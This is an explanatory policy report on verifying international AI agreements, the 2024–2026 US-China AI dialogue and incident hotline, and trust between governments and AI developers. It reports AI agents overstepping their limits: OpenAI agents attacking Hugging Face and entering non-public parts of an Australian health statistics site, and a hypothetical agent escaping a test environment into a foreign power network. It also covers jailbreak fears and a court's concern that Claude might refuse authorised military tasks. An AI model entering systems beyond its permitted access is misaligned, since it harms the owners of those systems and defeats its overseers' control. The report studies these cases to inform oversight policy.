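An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a developer is complying may also learn its trade secrets, and a record of how a government uses a model may reveal its military plans.

Harack and colleagues' main proposal is a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. A developer's own machines would first produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data are without disclosing them. The developer would later send the encrypted data to the neutral site, where a program would check that the data match the codes, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the verdict. The approach is promising, but each government would have to trust the site to withstand the other's best hackers. Past agreements on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons suggest when states and companies will accept that kind of risk.

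The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allows inspectors into ordinary chemical plants. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another country. That country can't refuse, and the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice. Even so, the main US chemical trade association helped negotiators design the rules and urged the Senate to approve the treaty. Companies could protect trade secrets through "managed access", for example by covering unrelated equipment. They also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. AI developers might accept inspection on similar terms if they helped write the rules and would lose customers by staying out. They would still have more to lose than most chemical companies, because most of their value is in files that fit on a set of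 hard drives.

Unlike the ban on chemical weapons, the 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the programme. States spent years negotiating a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the decision to concern about proprietary information. The US government also argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat. AI resembles biology more than chemistry here, because the same small biology laboratory can do legitimate or forbidden work and its know-how is valuable. The US objections suggest that a government will refuse to expose its companies' secrets for checks it thinks are weak. Governments could also reject sensors that work well on one chip but produce thousands of false alarms in a data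 centre.

Nuclear safeguards have lasted longest, partly because they never depend on a single source of evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the IAEA combines accounts of nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools and judged how feasible each equivalent would be technically, institutionally, politically and in the time available.

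Krawec discusses three of the verification tools in detail. A public database of news, research papers, patents and shipping records about AI rates highly, because independent researchers could start one without permission. Voluntary reporting rates in the middle, because it depends on developers being willing to report. Compulsory lists of all the hardware in a data centre rate low, because no international body has the power to demand them. The ratings reflect how much consent each tool needs, and the tools that need less consent also provide weaker evidence. A database can show that a government's declaration contradicts a company's press release, but only the hardware lists would give inspectors items to count.

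Nuclear safeguards have also missed violations. IAEA inspectors confirmed Iran's secret nuclear work only after an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002. Countries can stop inspections too. Russia halted American inspections under the New START treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following year. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on weapons, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before.

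*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the IAEA can't punish anyone and that the body that inspects chemical plants can do little more than suspend a member's privileges. Both rely on states and the UN Security Council, where tougher action against Syria over chemical weapons failed while Russia, which has a veto, supported Syria. An AI inspectorate would face the same obstacle if it caught the United States or China breaking the agreement, since both also have vetoes.

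*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the nuclear comparison fails because nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, while no comparable method detects a harmful AI system before it does harm. This is a good argument against expecting inspectors to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one against rules on compute, because chips, power and operations are physical or countable. Even a perfectly verified limit on compute would be useless, however, if compute turned out to have little to do with the danger.

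### The hard cases

Distributed training spreads one run across several smaller sites. The total number of chips stays about the same, so registers and staff reports still work, but no single site has to be large enough to stand out in satellite images. Harack and colleagues assumed that this would become practical with little loss of efficiency, and concluded that the rules would have to apply to small data centres as well as large ones. That would mean more inspections, many at sites that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

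Almost every form of outside detection works less well as models get smaller and need less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, a model that takes 29,000 H100s today would take about 9,700 in a year, slightly too few for satellites to detect reliably.

These checks cannot cover a model once its developer has published the weights online. Inspectors cannot count the copies or see who runs them, and adapting a model usually takes far less compute than training it. An agreement could require tests before publication, and inspectors could check that developers ran them. For models already published, states could at most monitor very large sites that run them.

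Secret military sites are more a political problem than a technical one. A government may refuse to show a rival a building that also contains weapons or intelligence systems. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from such equipment, which states could start doing now. They also want research on containerised data centres, which inspectors could examine before the military moved them to an undisclosed location. If states exempted military sites altogether, each would have to assume the other was training its best models there.

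### Catching a large violation in time

Verification only has to catch violations large enough to matter. The official aim of IAEA safeguards is to detect in time the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. If a lead in AI depends on very large amounts of compute, small violations gain a rival little, and the agreement can survive them.

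The more chips a site has, the less time inspectors have to stop a training run. The example run takes 100 days on 29,000 H100s. If inspectors discovered it on day 30 and the other governments took a week to respond, 63 days of training would remain. With 290,000 chips, the run would finish in 10 days, before anyone noticed. But a site that large takes many months to build and is much harder to hide, so inspectors should be able to install sensors before it opens. Slow methods such as satellite images and whistleblowing may be adequate for finding sites, but declared sites with very many chips need monitoring that works within hours.

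This reply is persuasive for the largest training runs today, but weaker where a small violation could be dangerous, for instance if a group adapted an existing model to help make a biological weapon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that even small-scale use of a frontier model might be dangerous, and that only network taps and features inside chips might be able to check such use.

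The reply will also weaken for training as the necessary compute falls, but not equally for every layer. Koopmanschap and Barten expect registers and the monitoring of declared chips to keep working at much smaller sizes, though at higher cost, because both track each chip individually. Only the search for undeclared chips depends on a site being large. States could therefore gain a good deal by starting a register before they agree on any limits, since each year without a register adds to the chips that inspectors would later have to find.

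## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had published three agreements on AI. They agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that officials should hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and that each government should be able to alert the other to an AI incident. All three are political commitments, and none limits what a company may train or release. American officials have also reported an agreement on military uses of AI, but it does not appear in China's official account of the same meeting.

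### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The American delegation came to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a Foreign Ministry official, objected to US restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main forum for AI governance. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round. Judging by the two sides' accounts, one reason may be that the Americans wanted to discuss safety separately from export controls, while China saw the controls as a large part of the problem. In January 2025 a new US administration replaced the American officials who had run the talks.

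On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with this one result. Both governments published the commitment. It probably required little of them, since neither had proposed handing that decision to a machine. It also doesn't cover AI in the early-warning systems that would inform the decision, define human control, or provide a way to check compliance.

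Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggests that other nuclear powers, including Russia, France and the United Kingdom, could join the Lima statement, and that China and the United States could add detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would need to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

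### Beijing, May 2026

Formal talks on AI risks then stopped for two years. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. It gave no details of what the dialogue would cover.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, aisafetychina reported. Only the American side stated this agenda, which would be awkward for China because Chinese developers have published many of the leading models that anyone can download. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

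Bessent also thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks. They began after eighteen.

### Washington, September 2026

On September 20, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks (Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry later described their conversation about AI as the first under the two countries' trade negotiations (Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI safety incidents, and that he hoped for a shared understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors (Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

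Xi arrived in Washington three days later. Trump said on September 24 that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He was partly right about China's position. China's Foreign Ministry had recently rejected American companies' calls to slow AI development and warned against spreading panic, as Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026) reported. But at the White House on September 24, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

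The two governments published their agreement at the end of the visit, in nearly identical words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would be by November 2026, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said it would be in November.

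The White House and Chinese versions differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House version refers to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese version refers only to "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term SI. The wording could matter because "superintelligence" normally means something far more advanced than current AI. An official who did not want to report an embarrassing accident could argue that the system involved was not advanced enough to count.

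The governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. China's Foreign Ministry said they would sign a memorandum on it, according to *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make good relations depend less on the two presidents.

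### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out that China's public summary of the dialogue had mentioned neither subject.

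Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the United States announced new limits on China's access to AI chips. Their accounts of the meeting differ more than those from September:

- **Trump** told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).
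- **Xi** called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The full Xinhua readout has Trump asking for more cooperation on "super intelligence" but does not mention guardrails.
- **Bessent** reported the most specific commitment a day later. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report).

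If China confirmed Bessent's account, the commitment would go well beyond the one made in Lima because it would also cover conventional weapons. But his two phrases describe different rules. A drone that chooses its own target makes a military decision, though few commanders would call one drone strike a major military action. Xi's general wish for human control is consistent with both rules but doesn't commit China to either. Until there is a text that both governments accept, Bessent's account is best treated as an American report of a conversation.

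It is also unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the Americans may count the summit itself as the promised dialogue. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents met for only an hour, and they also discussed trade and Iran. They could hardly have compared testing methods in that time, although their officials may have done so privately. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

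### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two countries have agreed on. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test environment and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for an attack. An early message from Washington could explain what had happened and help them stop the agent.

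For this to work, each side needs named staff on duty at all hours who can acknowledge a message without asking a minister first. They need a threshold for sending an alert, such as an AI system entering a computer network in the other country without permission. They also need a standard message format, in both languages, covering which system is involved, what it has done, whether it is still running and how to block it.

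Both governments must also protect what they learn. An alert may reveal a weakness in a company's security or a country's infrastructure that the receiving government could exploit. Companies will also hesitate to tell their own government about an accident if the report could be used against them. Bessent has already said publicly that OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, according to Now Finance. Finally, the staff need regular drills to test whether anyone answers and whether both sides understand the messages in the same way.

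None of these details is public. EconoTimes found no official statement about who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert, and Berkowitz found it unclear what the notifications would contain. The published agreement also does not cover confidentiality or drills. Governments have good reason to keep some details secret, such as the names of duty officers, but they could safely publish the threshold for a reportable incident, which companies will need to know to report incidents in time.

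The channel could be useless if a company is slow to report an incident, because a government can't warn a rival about something it doesn't know about. An OpenAI agent entered Australia's health statistics database in June 2026, but the public did not hear about it until September.

The channel could even make a late warning more dangerous, because silence would then suggest an attack. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect Washington to send an early warning after 80% of accidents, and to send one falsely describing the intrusion as an accident after 10% of attacks. If a warning arrives, the probability of an attack falls from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If none arrives, it rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. Without the channel, silence would not change the estimate. Each government therefore needs a reliable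 way to get reports from its own companies before it promises to pass them on.

### What happened to earlier hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It began as a teleprinter link, because written messages left less room for mistranslation and more time to think. Operators tested it every hour. Leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that US aircraft heading towards the area were only going to help the ship. An AI incident channel would mainly carry messages like this, in which one side explains an alarming event before the other misreads it.

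In 1971, the superpowers agreed on when to send such messages. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They could do this without agreeing to build fewer weapons. Similarly, the United States and China could agree on a threshold for AI alerts while continuing to compete.

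US-China hotlines have a worse record. In April 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan, US officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in China. The two countries opened a direct line between their defence ministries in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary, and his ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

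The United States tends to see a hotline as a tool for crises, while China has often treated contact as something it can withdraw in protest. Some Chinese officials have also compared hotlines to seat belts that encourage speeding, because a hotline might make American patrols near China's coast seem safer. An AI channel may do better, because companies in either country could cause an accident, which gives both governments a reason to want warnings. It would also help if technical staff ran the channel, since they could acknowledge a message without appearing to make a political concession. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact before an emergency. The hotline record supports them, because officials who speak every month are more likely to answer in a crisis.

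### Other ways to build confidence

A hotline is one kind of confidence-building measure, a modest and usually non-binding step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on how such measures might work for AI. The participants discussed six measures, some of which suit relations between the United States and China in late 2026 much better than others.

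| Measure | Prospects now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Good | Both governments have agreed to one, but the procedures are missing |
| Sharing information on incidents | Fair | Easier for accidents that cross a border than for failures inside a laboratory |
| Publishing what a model can do and how it was tested | Fair | Companies can do this without a treaty, but many now disclose less |
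| Marking AI-generated content | Good | It reveals few secrets, but does little about the gravest risks |
| Attacking models together to find flaws, and rehearsing crises | Mixed | Rehearsals are safe, but joint attacks would expose weaknesses |
| Sharing data and tests | Mixed | Methods are safer to share than test questions, which may contain dangerous knowledge |

Crisis rehearsals look like the best next step. Officials from both countries could work through an invented incident, such as the agent in the power company's network, and compare what each would have reported and when. They would not have to reveal anything about real models, and would find gaps in the incident channel before a real accident. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, proposed joint or parallel exercises like this in May 2026, along with technical exchanges on safety testing and a shared vocabulary for risks,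 according to aisafetychina. Parallel exercises, in which each country runs the same scenario at home, could begin even if relations were too poor for a joint one.

### How much should the talks cover?

Xiao calls a sweeping agreement between the two countries unrealistic and wants them to concentrate on narrow problems where the risk is clearly shared. Some Americans agree. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argued for a narrow technical exchange in 2026, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. This approach requires little from governments that distrust each other, and it could continue while they argue about trade. But it would not slow the AI race, because the two countries could have excellent incident reports and still push their developers to train ever more dangerous models.

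Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also wants a limited agenda, but argued in an article summarised by aisafetychina that exchanges must be mutual and that China would not be "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could meet this objection, since China might suspect that American tests would become the standard its companies had to meet. Cai also insists that countries of the global South take part. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, puts more weight on the two great powers, arguing that only they have the means to lead the world towards effective governance. China's official position is closer to Cai's. Xinhua reported that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that China was willing to continue the bilateral dialogue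 but wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance.

Under a more ambitious proposal, the United States would relax its export controls on chips, and China would accept safety limits or inspections in return. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, discussed this proposal and the case against it in 2026. The trade is attractive because it would give China something it has wanted since at least the Geneva talks. China would also have a reason to keep its promises, because the United States could stop the supply of chips if it didn't.

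A bargain that traded chips for safety commitments would be easier for China to reverse than for the United States. China could abandon a commitment in a day, but the United States could not take back chips it had already delivered, and those chips would help China train the models that the commitment was meant to restrain. No one can yet verify in detail what a foreign data centre is computing, so the United States might not notice a breach until it had lost much of its leverage. A government that received chips for behaving safely might also learn to hold back on safety until it was offered something in return.

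Supporters of the offer may overestimate its value to China. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent said in November that they had ordered few while China tried to build up its own chip industry (AsiaOne). China would want better chips more, but supplying them would be more dangerous. Renting Chinese companies computing power in data centres outside China would be safer than selling them chips, because the supplier could cut off access after a breach. But the November chip rule restricts such remote access too. For now, selling chips in return for promises therefore looks like a bad deal for the United States. Renting access in return for inspections would be more defensible, once the inspections work.

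The Asia Society, a US organisation that studies relations with Asia, argued in 2026 that the main obstacle is fragmented bureaucracy. Much evidence supports this. On the American side, Bessent runs the talks with China, but the Commerce Department writes the chip rules, and Bessent has disagreed publicly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about them. Lutnick also led the American discussion of AI at a meeting of G20 ministers in September, according to Guancha. In China, the Foreign Ministry announced the new dialogue, but the Commerce Ministry treats AI as part of its trade negotiations. On October 8, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the department responsible but did not name it (Wallstreetcn).

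Putting AI under the trade talks has advantages, since Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' trust. But trade officials don't usually know how to test a model or contain a runaway agent, and a quarrel over tariffs could stop the safety talks as well. The current trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027.

Better organisation would be enough to get the incident channel working, but it would not settle the dispute over chips, which is a real conflict of interest. Trump and Xi could use their meeting in Miami to name one office in each country to run the channel.

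## What would make governments and AI companies trust each other?

In an incident channel between the US and China, each government can report only what its country's companies have told it. In 2026, neither companies nor governments gave the other much reason to trust them. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models but did not publish its evidence, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia that one of its AI agents had got into a government health website.

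Governments need to examine dangerous models before the public can use them, and they need companies to report accidents quickly and honestly. They also need evidence they can check, because a developer has reasons to judge its own product favorably. Companies need rules they can plan around and officials who keep their secrets, treat competitors alike and explain their refusals. These needs are connected, because a government that learns little from wary companies will be tempted to act on whatever it hears elsewhere.

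### Voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

The United States now has a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare. The government has not published the rules, so outsiders don't know which models they cover, who has seen them, or whether a developer may still share a covered model with foreign governments.

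The system grew out of alarm over Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. In May, Trump pulled a draft order hours before the signing ceremony because of concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. He signed another version on June 2.

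The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. The order calls for protection of confidential information and intellectual property, and it does not authorise a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme will have gaps if a major developer stays out or 30 days is too short. It also warns that hackers may target the model details the government collects.

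On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had released them on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

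Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised this with the White House on June 11, after the administration asked for feedback. Officials then spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official told Fox Business the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses had damaged the government's trust.

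Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one software flaw. If so, withdrawing Fable protected nobody from that attack. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders judge who is right.

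The government had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. If the bypass had been serious, waiting for a full technical report could have left a dangerous tool available to a very large number of people. That would justify a short emergency suspension, followed within days by written reasons and an independent review. Export controls are poorly suited to this because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules on public notice and court review.

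The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos from June 26 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. The law firm Spencer Fane observes that these commitments were bilateral and left other developers unsure where they stood.

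OpenAI was also affected. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26, at the government's request, it gave the model to only a small group of partners. The administration cleared a wider release in July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner wrote for his employer, the liberal think tank Center for American Progress. The article argues that OpenAI could hardly ignore what had just happened to Anthropic.

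Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release any. Some secrecy is justified to protect the test questions, but Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a measure of computing power or capability that developers could use to tell whether they face review.

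"De facto licensing" fairly describes the government's power, but an ordinary licensing system also has criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Without these, companies have little protection and unequal treatment is harder to detect. According to Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans in June to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials may have judged Fable's safeguards to be weaker, or they may have disliked Anthropic. Published criteria would have made it easier to tell which.

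### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they could not agree on how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk.

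The Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

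The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised. An army can't plan an operation around software that may refuse to take part. Elected governments also have a good claim to decide which lawful weapons their forces use. But if Anthropic had agreed to every lawful use, it would have had little means of seeing what the military did with Claude. It could also reasonably doubt that current law accounts for the surveillance AI makes possible.

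A contract could ease some of this distrust. It could let the Pentagon test a fixed version of the model and bar the company from changing that version without notice. An auditor with security clearance could then check records of the model's use against an agreed list of uses. If the two sides still couldn't agree on the list, the Pentagon could buy from another company. Also punishing the first company discourages other suppliers from raising objections, including ones a government would want to hear.

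### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which had happened that same month. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, according to Spencer Fane.

The Australian government had to wait much longer, 84 days, for OpenAI to notify it of an incident. In June, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare reached parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website, that officials say were not public. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI says the model saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who made the incident public in September, says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining. Neither side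 has found evidence that the model reached anyone's personal records. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* criticised the tone of the company's message. Moon's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* (2026) reports that researchers revealed more incidents involving OpenAI's agents at about the same time.

A company may report an incident late because it did not notice it or because it noticed and said nothing. Better monitoring of agents would help with the first problem, and a legal deadline would help with the second. In either case, the government that most needed the information was not the one with authority over the company. Australia could ask OpenAI questions, but the company and its main regulators are in the United States.

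### Making it worthwhile to report

Suppose reporting an accident costs a company $10 million in repairs and bad publicity, and hiding it costs a total of $50 million if someone finds out. Reporting is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is above 20%. If every report also brings an investigation that costs the company $20 million, reporting is cheaper only when that chance is above 60%. A government can therefore get more reports by making discovery more likely, punishing concealment more heavily or going easier on companies that come forward.

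Since 1976, American aviation has protected pilots who report their own mistakes. They send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar arrangement for AI could protect a company that promptly reports an escaped agent, while leaving it liable for any damage and for lying.

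US policy in late 2026 may be discouraging AI companies from being candid. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC has a legitimate interest in whether companies told customers the truth about safety. But if its lawyers can use every internal incident report as evidence, companies will write fewer of them. The FTC could reduce this effect by promising lighter treatment for incidents that companies report promptly.

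Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An accompanying code of practice gives companies two to fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The Commission handled Mythos more gently than the US government did. It relied on developers' existing cybersecurity duties and supported a staged release, according to the newsletter techieray.

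Even this system might not have helped Australia, because the reports go to European authorities. A California law in force since January 2026 normally requires a report within 15 days, but it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. An agent that quietly enters a foreign database might fall under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developers, or it might not be covered at all.

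Whistleblowers make violations more likely to be discovered. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. California now forbids developers from punishing safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. EU protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026. These laws are most useful when employees can recognise a violation, so they work better with clear duties than with vague promises.

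### Have companies kept their promises?

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing and strong protection of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they did not describe, so the study is better evidence about openness than about safety. Still, undisclosed safeguards give a government little help in deciding which companies to trust.

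The Seoul summit commitments of 2024 have a similar record. Twenty companies had signed them, but by the end of 2025 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve with published frontier safety policies. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its word, which the company denied.

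Companies have also abandoned demanding promises. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligence, but Fortune reported the following year that the research team never received it. Also in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train models beyond a certain level unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Time reported that the company dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. That argument may be correct, but it applies to most voluntary promises that would make a company fall behind its competitors. Companies tend to keep the easy ones, such as publishing a policy, so governments should be cautious about relying on the commitments Anthropic made in June.

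Regular public reporting at least makes it easier to notice when a company changes course. Since February 2025, the OECD has run the Hiroshima framework, a voluntary scheme for reporting on the G7's code of conduct. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* describes the first round, in which 19 organisations from countries including Japan, the United States, Germany and Israel answered questions on seven themes, including finding and managing risks, handling incidents and labelling AI-generated content.

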